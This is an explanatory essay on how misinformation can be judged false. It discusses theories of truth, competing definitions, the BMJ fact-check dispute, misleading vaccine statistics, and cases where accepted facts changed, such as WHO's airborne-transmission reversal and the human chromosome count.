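# Judging whether information is faithful to the truth: epistemic relativism, changing facts and consensus

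## What it takes to call information false

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person who shares it. Disinformation is misinformation spread by someone who knows it is false. Anyone who uses either word has compared the information with a truth standard, such as the facts, the evidence, an official recommendation or the opinion of most experts, and found that the two do not match. Philosophers, fact-checkers, health researchers and lawmakers disagree about what that standard should be. The disagreement matters most when accepted facts change, when one situation allows several correct descriptions, or when communities differ over what counts as evidence.

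A dispute between a medical journal and a fact-checking company shows the difficulty of calling information false. On 2 November 2021 the BMJ published an investigation of Ventavia, a contractor that ran three of the 153 sites in the main trial of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. A whistleblower, Brook Jackson, had given the journal documents pointing to poor research practice there. Eight days later Lead Stories, one of ten companies under contract to Facebook to check posts in the United States, published a fact-check of the article, and Facebook users who linked to the article began to see a "Missing context" notice. *Facebook versus the BMJ* (Coombes and Davies, 2022), the journal's own account, objects that the fact-check identified no error. The fact-checker replied that he had questioned only the article's comprehensiveness. But the administrators of one private Facebook group received a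 message making the stronger charge that a post linking to the article was "partly false".

*Context Matters* (Lead Stories, 2022) defends the company by arguing that a writer can create a false impression out of true statements. In its invented news story, witnesses see a man loitering with an axe near a deadly house fire, the police suspect arson, and an investigation connects him to several other people at the scene. Every sentence is true, but the story omits that the man is a fireman. Readers of the BMJ article did draw false conclusions. The Twitter account of the Russian vaccine Sputnik V announced that, according to the journal, Pfizer had falsified data. The article's allegations were about Ventavia, and according to Lead Stories, its only details about falsified data came from a list in which a Ventavia executive named "falsifying data" among the matters to raise with three staff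 members.

These misreadings are weaker evidence than Lead Stories took them to be, because a rival vaccine's publicity account and anti-vaccine websites had their own reasons to exaggerate. Miguel Hernán, a Harvard epidemiologist, complained more specifically that the journal should have opened with the fact that the problems affected three of 153 sites. Both parties could be right, since the article might contain no false sentence and still leave many readers with false beliefs.

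### Claims, facts and truth

A claim is something a person asserts, and it can be true or false. "Ventavia staff altered trial data" is a claim. A fact is something that is the case, whether or not anyone knows it. Either someone at Ventavia altered data or nobody did, and whichever is true would still be a fact if every document were destroyed.

An accepted fact is a claim that a community treats as established at a given time, and it may turn out false. Adams, Osman and colleagues mention Piltdown Man in *(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem?* (2023). Charles Dawson presented this supposed "missing link" in the early 1910s from remains found in an English village. In 1953 three scientists showed that the find was a fabrication, so the claim had been false for the forty or so years that many people accepted it.

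Evidence is whatever bears on whether a claim is true, such as a measurement, a document or a witness's testimony. A belief has justification when the evidence, or some other good reason, supports it well enough. Justified beliefs can be false: a museum visitor in 1920 who trusted the experts on Piltdown had decent grounds. Knowledge requires truth as well, so nobody ever knew that Piltdown Man had lived. (Philosophers dispute what else knowledge takes, because a well-supported belief can come out true by luck.)

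Fallibilism is the view that any of our beliefs could be mistaken, even well-supported ones. The US National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) takes this view of science, saying that more data can reduce uncertainty but never eliminate it. It adds that some explanations, such as the circulation of the blood, have survived so much testing that substantial change is very unlikely. So a fallibilist can consider some beliefs less doubtful than others. The possibility that we are wrong about something also doesn't imply that there is no truth about it.

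What, then, is it for a claim to be true? The minimal answer comes from the logician Alfred Tarski:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) explains that Tarski set a condition for any adequate theory of truth for a language. For every sentence of that language, the theory must imply a sentence of the form "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white." This condition tests theories but leaves open which one is right. It does show that to find out whether "snow is white" is true, one looks into the colour of snow, since the part after "if and only if" mentions no speaker, evidence or authority.

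The correspondence theory tries to explain more, holding that a belief is true when it corresponds to a fact. G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell held versions of it from about 1910. On a modern reconstruction, the proposition that Ramey sings has two parts, Ramey (an opera singer) and singing. The proposition is true if the world contains a fact built from the same parts in the same arrangement. The proposition that Ramey dances is false if there is no such fact about Ramey and dancing. Critics object that nobody has fully explained what "corresponding" is, and that it is unclear which fact could make a negative claim true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021), deflationists think the traditional theories share the mistake of assuming that truth has a nature to uncover. A fact-checker can mostly ignore this dispute, because both camps accept Tarski's sentence about snow.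 Relativists about truth are harder to ignore, because they hold that a claim is true only relative to a perspective or framework.

### Three questions that get mixed up

Calling a claim false raises three separate questions: what makes the claim true or false, how we can tell which it is, and who may label it false.

The claim that Ventavia staff altered data is true or false because of what people at those three sites did in 2020. We could find out from the documents Jackson supplied and from whatever Pfizer or the US drug regulator found when they looked. A contract between Facebook and Lead Stories settled who could attach the label. Facebook's parent company, Meta, told publishers to take complaints to the fact-checker itself, so the BMJ had little recourse when Lead Stories declined to withdraw its article. Such arrangements can change quickly, without affecting whether the claim about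 Ventavia is true. CIVICUS's *Fact-checking is not censorship, but a tool to provide context and evidence* (2026), an interview with the head of an Argentine fact-checking organisation, reports that in September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes, which users rather than companies write, in 16 Spanish-speaking countries.

It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. *The “Loci” of Misinformation and Its Correction*, a study of online mental health communities, cites a general definition of health misinformation as a claim of fact that is "currently false due to a lack of scientific evidence". But a lack of evidence does not make a claim false. Blood circulated in 1500, although William Harvey did not publish the evidence for it until 1628. Read literally, the definition implies that the claim "blood circulates" was false until he published and then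 became true.

Someone who has shown only that a claim is unsupported should not call it false, even if a charitable reader will take "false" here to mean "unsupported". An unsupported health claim may still deserve a warning, and missing evidence sometimes counts against a claim when people have searched hard in the places where it ought to be.

### The range of definitions

In *Defining Misinformation and Related Terms in Health-Related Literature*, El Mikati, Hoteit and colleagues (2023) collected 75 definitions from 41 systematic reviews of health research and judged them largely consistent. The definitions cover five terms, including "infodemic" (roughly, an overload of information during an outbreak), and only 20 of them define misinformation. The counts below show how many definitions of the two main terms contain each idea; one definition can contain several.

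| Idea in the definition | Misinformation (20 definitions) | Disinformation (19 definitions) |
|---|---|---|
| False, inaccurate or incorrect | 15 | 13 |
| Misleading | 5 | 8 |
| Clearly unsubstantiated or verifiably false | 3 | – |
| Based on expert opinion | 2 | – |
| Intentional | 5 | 15 |
| Unintentional | 7 | – |

The definitions conflict most clearly over intent. Misinformation is unintentional under seven of them and intentional under five. None of the 41 reviews explained how to apply its definition, such as how to establish that something is inaccurate.

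Researchers use the term "misinformation" more loosely than its definitions allow. In *Defining Health Misinformation*, Pope, Byrne and colleagues (2026) read 60 health papers published between 2016 and 2022 and found that researchers applied the label to opinions, personal stories and true information taken out of context. One study asked parents why they did not intend to vaccinate their daughters against human papillomavirus, and counted the answer that the vaccine was not necessary as "vaccine misinformation", though no test could show that opinion to be false. Pope and colleagues also note from earlier work that as many as 85% of research papers never report a definition.

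Definitions of misinformation fall into four groups: information that is false, misleading, intentionally deceptive, or contrary to the evidence. The first is the oldest and simplest. *Misinformation* (Zeng and Brennen, 2023) quotes Fox, who wrote in 1983 that information need not be true but misinformation must be false. Under this definition, whether the label applies depends directly on what makes a claim true. The definition also doesn't count the story of the fireman as misinformation.

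Fox takes a side in a dispute about whether information has to be true. In 1952 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap measured the information in a sentence by how improbable the sentence is, whether or not it is true. Its content is 1 − *p*, where *p* is its probability. A contradiction has probability 0, so it has the maximum content. Floridi (2007), in *In Defence of the Veridical Nature of Semantic Information*, finds that absurd and argues that something counts as information only if it is true, just as only truths can be known. He says that if a copyist replaces a true sentence in the last surviving manuscript with a false one, information has been lost. Scarantino and Piccinini, in *Information Without Truth*, reply that the main notions of information in cognitive science and computer science allow for false information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions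 of Information* (2005) gives the example of a caterer for an event that 200 people will attend, who is helped more by the false forecast "201" than by the true forecast "between 100 and 200". This doesn't settle the dispute, because Floridi separates being informative from being information and so can accept that a false forecast is more useful. If he is right, misinformation is not a kind of information, just as a forged banknote is not a kind of money. Either way, a fact-checker still has to find out whether the claim is true.

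Definitions in the second group depend on whether information misleads people. Weatherall and O'Connor (2023), in *Fake News!*, describe misleading content as content that tends to make its audience's beliefs less accurate. Their example is the true statement that the *Lancet*, a respected medical journal, published an article linking autism and vaccines. The statement leaves out that the journal retracted the article in 2010 and that hundreds of later studies failed to replicate the finding. Harris (2024), in *Higher-order misinformation*, adds that a doctored photograph can misinform although it is hardly a claim, and so defines misinformation by its tendency to distort people's thinking. These definitions cover the fireman story, but their drawback is that whether an item misleads depends on what its audience already believes. The same sentence about the *Lancet* can be misinformation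 in one setting and harmless when read by a medical historian who knows about the retraction.

Most writers distinguish disinformation by its intent to deceive. Some treat it as one kind of misinformation, while others use "misinformation" only for honest mistakes. Those who agree that intent matters still disagree about whose intent counts. Suppose one person says that sunspots are the main cause of global climate change, knowing this is untrue, and a second person believes it and repeats it. Weatherall and O'Connor call it disinformation from the first speaker and misinformation from the second. Harris calls it disinformation from the second speaker too, provided that the repetition serves a plan to deceive. Don Fallis, another philosopher, does not require a plan and asks whether the content has the function of misleading, in the biological sense of "function". Weatherall and O'Connor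 object that vaccine rumours among sincere, worried parents could pass that test too. The National Academies committee left intent out of its definition because intent belongs to the person sharing the information and is often very hard to determine.

Definitions in the last group replace truth with evidence, or with some group's judgment of the evidence. The National Academies committee measures claims about science against the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time, and a related proposal uses faithfulness to known facts as the standard. In 2017, Southwell and colleagues (also quoted by Zeng and Brennen) went much further and counted as misinformation any claim that lacks universal or near-universal consensus as true, at a particular moment, on the basis of evidence. That definition includes both sides of every live scientific controversy, even whichever side is right. One study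 of Facebook parenting groups, in the sample of Pope and colleagues, counted as misinformation whatever appeared to contradict the childhood vaccination recommendations of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the American Academy of Pediatrics. This may be a good way to sort thousands of posts, because those recommendations rest on a great deal of research. But it detects disagreement with two institutions, and a researcher who reports the result as a count of falsehoods confuses the question of who may apply the label with the question of what makes a claim false.

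Adams and colleagues think most definitions of misinformation have in common that it departs from established "ground truths", but they do not try to give criteria for what those truths are. Zeng and Brennen find that researchers usually decide what is true using the best available evidence and expert consensus, which are easier to identify on some topics than on others. They point out that in a fast-moving event such as the Covid-19 pandemic, evidence can be scarce while experts are still changing their minds.

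## Faithfulness to known facts

During a pandemic, a fact-checker can find out what most doctors accept today, but not whether they will still accept it next year. One proposal is for the fact-checker to make the more modest claim that a post is unfaithful to known facts, rather than false. This means the post disagrees with what people accept as fact at the time.

Filipo Sharevski, a security researcher at DePaul University, and three co-authors designed an experimental social media platform around this idea. *VoxPop* (2021) describes a "Faithfulness-To-Known-Facts" score for each post and a cumulative score for each user. The designers hoped the scores would get users to regulate themselves, so that the platform would not have to either decide what is true or leave speech uncontrolled. A graded score can describe a long post with nine sound claims and one bad one more accurately than the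 label "false".

### From falsity to relativism

A year later, much the same group argued that even this modest notion runs into trouble. In a short passage of a paper on how ordinary people think about misinformation, Sharevski, Pieroni and colleagues (2022), in *Folk Models of Misinformation on Social Media*, compare several ways of defining the term and find a difficulty in each. Two of the definitions, "false" and "unfaithful to known facts", form a chain:

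1. If misinformation is false information, a judge needs a universal truth to compare it with.
2. Establishing a universal truth is difficult and depends on collective consensus.
3. The difficulty comes from people's radically subjective interpretations of truth. So the judge has to consider how faithful the information is to the facts known at a given time, since facts could change, be refuted or be reformulated.
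4. But faithfulness requires a plurality of facts, which makes it ill-defined too.
5. A plurality of facts leads to "further confusions of epistemic relativism".

Epistemic relativism is the view that what counts as good evidence depends on a system of standards, and that no such system is absolutely correct. Sharevski and colleagues present the last two steps only as something "one could argue".

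The chain of reasoning goes wrong early, because "universal truth" can mean a truth that holds for everyone or a truth that everyone accepts. It was true for everyone that blood circulates even before Harvey showed it, so a claim that conflicted with it was already false. Consensus matters when the judge wants other people to accept the verdict. That is a real difficulty, but it concerns persuasion and doesn't make falsity depend on agreement. The remark that facts can be refuted is similarly ambiguous. Scientists refuted a claim about Piltdown Man that had been accepted as fact but was never true.

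The step from many facts to relativism also needs more support. A building's height and its age are two facts about it, and having both doesn't support relativism. The existence of many facts would threaten the idea of a correct verdict only if the facts contradicted each other, or if only a community's own standards could settle which of them to use. Facts can't contradict each other if a fact is something that is the case. The second possibility needs an argument, which the passage doesn't give.

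Three of the steps carry citations, and it is worth seeing what the cited works support. For the dependence of truth on consensus, the paper cites Southwell, Thorson and Sheble (2017), in *The persistence and peril of misinformation*, a magazine article whose opening paragraphs speak simply of people sharing "inaccurate information" for thousands of years. The article does connect truth with consensus, but in a summary of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that truth is possible only collectively, as a product of consensus. So the citation shows that a well-known philosopher held the view and gives no reason to share it. (Southwell and colleagues' consensus definition of misinformation, from the same year, is a rule for applying the word, and one can adopt it without thinking that consensus makes claims true.)

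Sharevski and colleagues cite their own *VoxPop* paper for the point that known facts change. The citation is fair as a source for the phrase, but it is weak support for the idea that truth is radically subjective, since a design for scoring posts is not evidence about the nature of truth.

The citation for relativism is the least apt. It is a 2016 *Nature* essay by the philosopher Kathleen Higgins, reprinted in Scientific American as *Post-Truth*. Higgins was writing against the routine acceptance of political lies, and she brings up relativism to consider whether philosophers are to blame for that acceptance. She doesn't discuss faithfulness or a plurality of facts. She also describes epistemic relativism as the view that truth can vary with context, which is relativism about truth. Someone could hold that standards of evidence differ between communities and that none is absolutely correct,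 and still think the truth is the same for all of them. Higgins doesn't object to mild forms of relativism, such as the idea that what is true for humans probably differs from what is true for a fly. She thinks the extreme form, on which truth varies from person to person, leaves little room for debate.

*Folk Models of Misinformation on Social Media* (Sharevski, Devine and colleagues, 2023), the version of the study published the following year, starts by defining misinformation more plainly, as "false or inaccurate information", whatever the intent of those who spread it.

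### Which claim, known to whom, and when

A notion can be unclear even if an argument against it is weak. "Faithful to known facts" is incomplete in the same way as "taller", which needs something to compare with. Calling a claim unfaithful means little until the judge has said which claim they mean, which facts to compare it with, who knows those facts, and as of what date.

The choice of claim matters because people convey more than they state. *Defining and Measuring Scientific Misinformation* (Southwell, Brennen and colleagues, 2022) describes a video from May 2021 about Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine. The video showed a genuine US government safety sheet for a lipid with the same name as one of the vaccine's ingredients, and the sheet warned of chloroform, a carcinogen. But products with the same name can carry different warnings if they are made differently, and there was no evidence that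 Moderna's process used chloroform. The claim that such a sheet exists is faithful to known facts, but viewers would naturally take away the unfaithful claim that the vaccine contains a carcinogen. To account for this, the National Academies committee covers whatever information "asserts or implies". It leaves open whether a researcher should judge single posts or the larger story that many posts form together.

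Standards also differ on whose knowledge counts. Sharevski and colleagues write at one point of facts "known to the public", while the National Academies committee looks to the evidence that scientists accept. The two can differ. In October 2021, the claim that Ventavia had run its trial sites without problems was consistent with everything the public knew about the company, but not with the documents that Brook Jackson had. Under a standard based on public knowledge, the claim would have counted as faithful until the BMJ published its investigation and unfaithful afterwards, though nothing about the trial sites had changed.

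In the strict sense of "known", only truths can be known, so any claim that contradicts a known fact is false. A judge who calls such a claim "unfaithful" is still judging truth, only more cautiously, because they don't condemn false claims that nobody can yet refute. If "known" just means "accepted", the judge doesn't need to determine the truth, but may condemn true claims. For example, Piltdown Man was a forgery, but anyone who said so in 1920 was unfaithful to the accepted facts.

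This example also shows why the verdict needs a date, since the same sentence agreed with the accepted facts in 1954. Southwell and colleagues' 2022 definition, like the National Academies', includes the phrase "at the time". They add that their approach ultimately suggests that a claim is true when it corresponds to a momentarily stable set of evidence and consensus, rather than to an external reality. They didn't have to concede that, because a judge can report that a claim departs from the best evidence of 1920 and leave open whether it is true, much as a court can find a charge unproven without finding the defendant innocent.

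It is also unclear whether a claim agrees with the facts only if they support it, or whenever they don't contradict it. For example, no known fact supports or contradicts the claim that the number of people in London at noon yesterday was even. Southwell and colleagues count both demonstrably false and unsubstantiated claims as scientific misinformation. This is defensible for researchers collecting bad health advice, as long as they report the two separately.

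### Why one fact is not enough

The choice of facts causes the most trouble, because true statements can mislead by omission, as in the story of the fireman. For example, suppose a disease spreads through a country of 1,000,000 people, 90% of whom are vaccinated, and the vaccinated and unvaccinated are otherwise alike.

| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
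| Deaths per 10,000 people | 2 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Deaths | 180 | 100 | 280 |

A newspaper correctly reports that most of the people who died of a disease, 180 of 280 (64%), had been vaccinated against it. The vaccine cuts the risk of death by 80%, from 10 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, but many readers will conclude from the report that it does nothing or does harm. Most of the dead were vaccinated because 90% of the country was. If nobody had been vaccinated, the disease would have killed 1,000 people, and if everybody had been, it would have killed 200, all of them vaccinated. At these risks, most of the dead will be vaccinated once more than about 83% of the country is.

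In November 2022 The Washington Post ran a headline of this kind, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". It was based on the finding that 58% of the Americans who died of Covid-19 that August had been vaccinated. The article explained that this was partly because most Americans were vaccinated by then, and older people, who were most at risk, were especially likely to be. People who saw only the headline missed that explanation.

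How little the 58% says by itself is easy to calculate. Let *s* be the share of the dead who had the vaccine and *v* the share of the population who had it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the risk of a vaccinated person relative to an unvaccinated one is

*s* / (1 − *s*) × (1 − *v*) / *v*.

In the invented country this gives 180/100 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.2, the 80% reduction again. Now put in 58% for *s*. If half the population had had the vaccine, the relative risk would be 1.38, so vaccinated people would be 38% more likely to die. If 90% had, it would be 0.15, and they would be 85% less likely to die. So the same headline figure fits a harmful vaccine and a very good one. (Neither number is an estimate for the real vaccine, because vaccinated Americans were older on average and had received their doses at different times.)

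Such a headline agrees with the death count, and nothing else in the table contradicts it. It would pass even if a judge of faithfulness checked it against every known fact. The judge can find the problem only by asking what readers will infer and comparing that with the facts left out, here the number of people in each group. So Sharevski and colleagues are right that faithfulness needs more than one fact. A single score for a post like this would be hard to interpret, since it would have to combine full marks for the sentence with almost none for what it suggests.

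The verdict still doesn't depend on the judge's outlook. The numbers in the table are consistent with each other, and anyone who wants to know whether the vaccine protects people needs both death rates, whatever their politics. Someone planning hospital beds might need only the death counts. The question determines which facts are relevant, and a judge who states the question lets other people check the choice of facts.

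It can be hard to know when to stop adding facts. Suppose the vaccinated people in the example were mostly old, contrary to what was assumed, and old people die of the disease more often. Then the 80% understates how well the vaccine protects a person of any given age. A further fact might shift the estimate again. Choosing facts takes judgment, and judges can be careless or partisan. But someone who left out age was still wrong about the vaccine, and more data can show that.

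### What 235 social media users meant by misinformation

Sharevski and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how ordinary users understand misinformation. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to recruit US adults who regularly used social media and had come across misinformation there. After running a pilot with 30 people and removing low-quality responses, they had 235 participants. Each spent about 40 minutes answering open-ended questions for $6.20, and 64 accepted an offer to say more afterwards. Of the participants, 115 described themselves as left-leaning, 61 as moderate, 49 as right-leaning and 10 as apolitical.

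Two researchers coded the answers independently, and their agreement averaged .86 across all the questions, measured by Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when two coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If they would have agreed on half the answers by chance, a kappa of .86 would mean they agreed on 93%. The two researchers could therefore apply the categories consistently, though other categories might have been better.

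The researchers sorted the answers into five "folk models", or everyday theories of what misinformation is, and described each by how it relates to known facts.

| Folk model | Relation to known facts | Supposed purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Political (counter)argumentation | Faithful to selected facts that suit a political context | Setting an agenda or winning an argument |
| Out-of-context narratives | Questionable, because the information appears in an improbable context | Speculation |
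| Inherently fallacious information | Unfaithful | Irrelevant |
| External propaganda | Fluctuates as the context shifts | Propaganda, division or profit |
| Entertainment | Tangential | Amusement |

The political model was the most common, followed by out-of-context narratives, and both were more common than the third model, on which misinformation simply gets the facts wrong. Participants with the political model complained of "selective facts", and one described people "taking little soundbite facts completely out of context". Their complaints were closer to the vaccine headline than to Piltdown Man. This fits the view that a definition limited to false statements misses much of what people object to, though their complaint that the *other side* picks its facts may reflect partisanship as much as the information itself.

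People who hold the propaganda model, unlike those who hold the other models, judge information by who sent it. According to Sharevski and colleagues, they might reject information that rests entirely on factual evidence if it seemed to come from an organised campaign. Participants also disagreed about which news organisations to trust. Some avoided Fox News and Breitbart, while others avoided The New York Times, NBC, CNN and The Washington Post. If each group took its known facts only from the outlets it trusted, the same post could be faithful to one group's facts and unfaithful to the other's.

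The study has several limits. The researchers deliberately didn't report how many people held each model, so the most common of the five might account for well under half the sample. They relied on what people said about their habits and didn't observe them online, and all the participants were American. The participants also read a definition of misinformation before giving their own, because answers in the pilot had drifted towards complaints about editorial policy. That definition began with "false or inaccurate information" and then listed trolling, rumours and hoaxes. The opening words should have pushed people towards the third model, which makes it more striking that this model wasn't more common. But the list may have suggested some of the other answers.

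Sharevski and colleagues decline to call any of the models correct because nobody is an expert on misinformation in general, the facts could come from any field, and later work could refute them. That is sensible for a study of how people think, but the models may not work equally well for telling true from false, which the study didn't measure. Rejecting accurate information because of who sent it is a poor way to judge what is true. Even the participants who saw misinformation as political argument seem to have assumed that there were facts to get right. Several of them reasoned that when two sides contradict each other, at least some misinformation is probably spreading, because "both claim and counter claim can't be true at the same time".

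## Three ways in which facts change

Sharevski and colleagues tied a judgment to the facts of a given time because known facts "could change, be refuted, or reformulated". These three verbs describe different events. The world can change, so that a claim stops being true. Someone can show that a claim everybody accepted had always been false. Or people can redefine a word, so that an old sentence makes a new claim. Arguments that truth is relative because facts change usually treat these events as the same.

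### Changes in the world

"Barack Obama is the president of the United States" was true in 2016 and false in 2018, but people who said it in 2016 were not mistaken. The sentence can change from true to false because it leaves out the date, which listeners infer from when it is said. A dated sentence, such as "Obama was president on 1 March 2016", remains true. Someone who said the undated sentence in 2018 was making a different claim, about 2018.

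Some philosophers prefer to treat this as a single claim that is true at one time and false at another. That makes truth relative to time, but in a harmless way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* quotes Paul Boghossian, who describes relativists as thinking they have discovered an "unexpected" relation between the truths in some area and a further parameter, such as a moral code. But we already expect who holds an office to depend on the date, and the date does not depend on any community's outlook.

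The missing date is easier to overlook in other claims. In *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) recount that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said in August 2021 that the delta variant of the Covid-19 virus spread almost as easily as chickenpox, and that the omicron variant, which appeared later that year, also spread remarkably fast. The virus had evolved, so an estimate of its contagiousness that was correct for spring 2020 would have been too low by the end of 2021. Anyone who repeated that estimate in 2022 without its date would have been making a false claim.

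### Refuting an accepted fact

From the early 1920s until 1956, biologists accepted that human cells have 48 chromosomes, the structures that carry the genes. These cells usually have 46. Adding a date doesn't correct the claim, because "human cells had 48 chromosomes in 1950" is also false.

Ferguson-Smith (2015), in *History and evolution of cytogenetics*, describes how the miscount of human chromosomes persisted. In 1912 de Winiwarter reported 47 chromosomes in cells from the testis and 48 in cells from the ovary. In 1921 Theophilus Painter found the Y chromosome, which de Winiwarter had missed, and settled on 48 for both sexes, although he noted in 1923 that he could count only 46 in his best cells. By 1956 at least 40 more studies had arrived at 48.

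Counting was hard because the chromosomes lay crowded together under the microscope. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* reports that in 1952 Tao-Chiuh Hsu published counts of 48 chromosomes in all four of the skin cells he examined and in 91 of 124 spleen cells (73%). The other spleen cells had between 44 and 49, and only 11 of them had 46. Because the counts varied this much, the accepted number probably influenced how researchers counted the unclear cells.

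During the same work Hsu discovered by accident that a dilute salt solution spreads chromosomes apart. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan combined this treatment with cultured cells and colchicine, a drug that stops cells in the middle of dividing, when chromosomes are easiest to see. They counted 46 chromosomes, and Ford and Hamerton immediately confirmed the number in a different type of cell. Russian researchers had been using the salt treatment since 1934. Ferguson-Smith attributes part of the delay in learning the number to poor communication between East and West and to Stalin's purge of geneticists, but these did not affect the number itself.

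The World Health Organization (WHO) revised its account of how Covid-19 spreads much faster, though its critics thought it was far too slow. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, a sociological study of infection control during the pandemic, reports that the WHO's director-general told a press conference on 11 February 2020 that the virus was airborne, then took the word back, calling it a "military word". On 28 March the WHO tweeted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne". In the accompanying image, *FACT CHECK* (2020), it said that the droplets from an infected person's coughs, sneezes and speech are too heavy to hang in the air and quickly fall.

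WHO gave its evidence for this in *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), a brief published the next day. An analysis of 75,465 cases in China had reported no airborne transmission, and researchers at two sites treating Covid-19 patients had found no genetic material from the virus in air samples. In one laboratory experiment the virus had lasted up to three hours in floating particles, but WHO discounted this because the researchers had made the particles with a powerful machine that does not reproduce a human cough. WHO accepted that some hospital procedures might make the virus airborne, and asked for more studies. This evidence supported the claim that nobody had yet shown airborne transmission in ordinary settings, but the tweet went further and said that it did not happen. The CDC and its European counterpart were already recommending airborne precautions for the care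 of any Covid-19 patient.

WHO changed its position in steps. Jimenez and colleagues report that it first conceded that airborne transmission was possible but unlikely, and in November 2020 began to promote ventilation. In April 2021 it said that aerosols, particles fine enough to float, were important. In December 2021 it stated clearly on one web page that the virus spreads through the air at short and long range. The CDC accepted airborne transmission on its website in September 2020, removed the statement three days later, and acknowledged the importance of inhaled aerosols in May 2021. Jimenez and colleagues include scientists who had pressed WHO to change its position, so their explanation for the delay, a century-old dogma about droplets, comes from one side of the dispute, although the dates do not depend on it.

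Britain's official Covid-19 Inquiry published a report on the health service in March 2026. According to Hazards Campaign (2026), which lobbies for safer workplaces, the Inquiry documented that for more than fifteen months, infection control guidance wrongly assumed droplet transmission. The claim in the tweet was false when WHO made it, and whether it was also misinformation depends on the definition.

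### Reformulating a concept

In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union, the body that classifies objects in space, voted to define a planet in the solar system as an object that orbits the Sun, has enough gravity to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition because it shares its region with many other icy bodies, so schoolbooks that listed nine planets became out of date.

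Astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006 after discovering other bodies, including Eris, which is about Pluto's size and which Mike Brown's team announced in 2005. They had to either count Eris as a planet, and probably many more bodies after it, or draw a line somewhere. Pluto itself had not changed, and astronomers had not discovered a mistake about it. In the older, looser sense of the word, "Pluto is a planet" was true in 1990 and is still true, while in the 2006 sense it was already false in 1990, so no claim went from true to false.

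Astronomers also refuted an earlier estimate of Pluto's mass. In the 1930s they estimated that it was roughly the same as the Earth's. In 1978 James Christy discovered Pluto's moon Charon, whose orbit let astronomers calculate the mass properly, at about one five-hundredth of the Earth's. Textbooks that gave the old mass were wrong, whereas those that listed nine planets were using the word "planet" as people then used it.

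Both kinds of change took place in the argument over Covid-19. In the March 2020 brief, "airborne" meant carried by particles smaller than about 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) over distances greater than 1 metre. WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* (2024) drops both limits, so airborne transmission now means inhaling infectious particles of any size, from near or far. Several of Jimenez's co-authors sat on the group that advised WHO on the new terms, and one, Yuguo Li, co-chaired it.

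The March 2020 image also warned that people within 1 metre of a patient could catch the virus by breathing it in. This contradicts the image's original claim under the 2024 definition but not under the 2020 one, so WHO's reversal was partly a change of vocabulary. It was also a correction, because the virus travels further than a metre, which made the original claim false even under the 2020 definition.

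The concept of mass is a harder case. Isaac Newton treated mass as the quantity of matter in a body, which stays the same however fast the body moves. Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905) has two quantities in its place. The rest mass *m* is the same for every observer. The relativistic mass is

*m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *v* is the body's speed and *c* is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light the square root is 0.8, so a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. For an airliner flying at 250 metres per second the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newton had no reason to separate them. Neither quantity does everything he thought mass did:

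| Newton's claim | If "mass" means rest mass | If "mass" means relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| A body's mass is the same at every speed | True | False |
| A body's momentum is its mass times its velocity | False, though very nearly true at low speeds | True |

Astronomers can state both senses of "planet" and say which one a textbook used. Physicists today usually use "mass" to mean rest mass, but Newton's "mass" does not exactly match either rest mass or relativistic mass, the two quantities in Einstein's theory. It is therefore unclear whether Newton's claim about momentum was true.

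### How often accepted claims fail

Medicine offers the best measurements of how often accepted claims fail, because doctors publish many conclusions and later researchers test many of them. *Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues, 2002) covers 474 conclusions about cirrhosis and hepatitis in adults, taken from articles published between 1945 and 1999. In 2000 a panel of experts rated 285 of them (60%) as true, 91 (19%) as obsolete and 98 (21%) as false. The "half-life of truth", the time until half of the conclusions no longer held, was 45 years.

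The phrase exaggerates what Poynard and colleagues found. *Keeping up with medical 'truth'* (Clough, 2002), an editorial on the study, explains that "obsolete" conclusions were still true. The panel therefore considered 376 of the 474 conclusions (79%) true, and nearly half of those that did not survive had only stopped being useful. The editorial also gives a 50-year survival rate of 26%, whereas a half-life of 45 years would leave 46% if conclusions expired at a constant rate. Perhaps conclusions expire faster as they age, but only those published before about 1950 could have been followed for 50 years, so the last part of the curve is based on few cases.

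Conclusions reached with better methods did not last longer. After 20 years, the share of conclusions that survived was 87% for non-randomised studies and 85% for randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. For meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, it was 57%, give or take 10 points. Among randomised trials, 68% of conclusions that a treatment did not work survived after 50 years, compared with 14% of conclusions that it did. A report that a drug works can be true and still become obsolete when a better drug appears, which may explain part of that gap. The panel's ratings also reflect what experts accepted in 2000, so a later panel might rate some conclusions differently.

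*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez et al., 2019) looked at treatments instead of conclusions. It covered 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices, published in *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. It identified 396 "medical reversals", in which a trial found a practice already in use to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. One involved bevacizumab, a drug costing $88,000 a year per patient, which US regulators approved for advanced breast cancer in 2008. Later research showed that it did not improve overall survival, and the regulators withdrew the approval in 2011.

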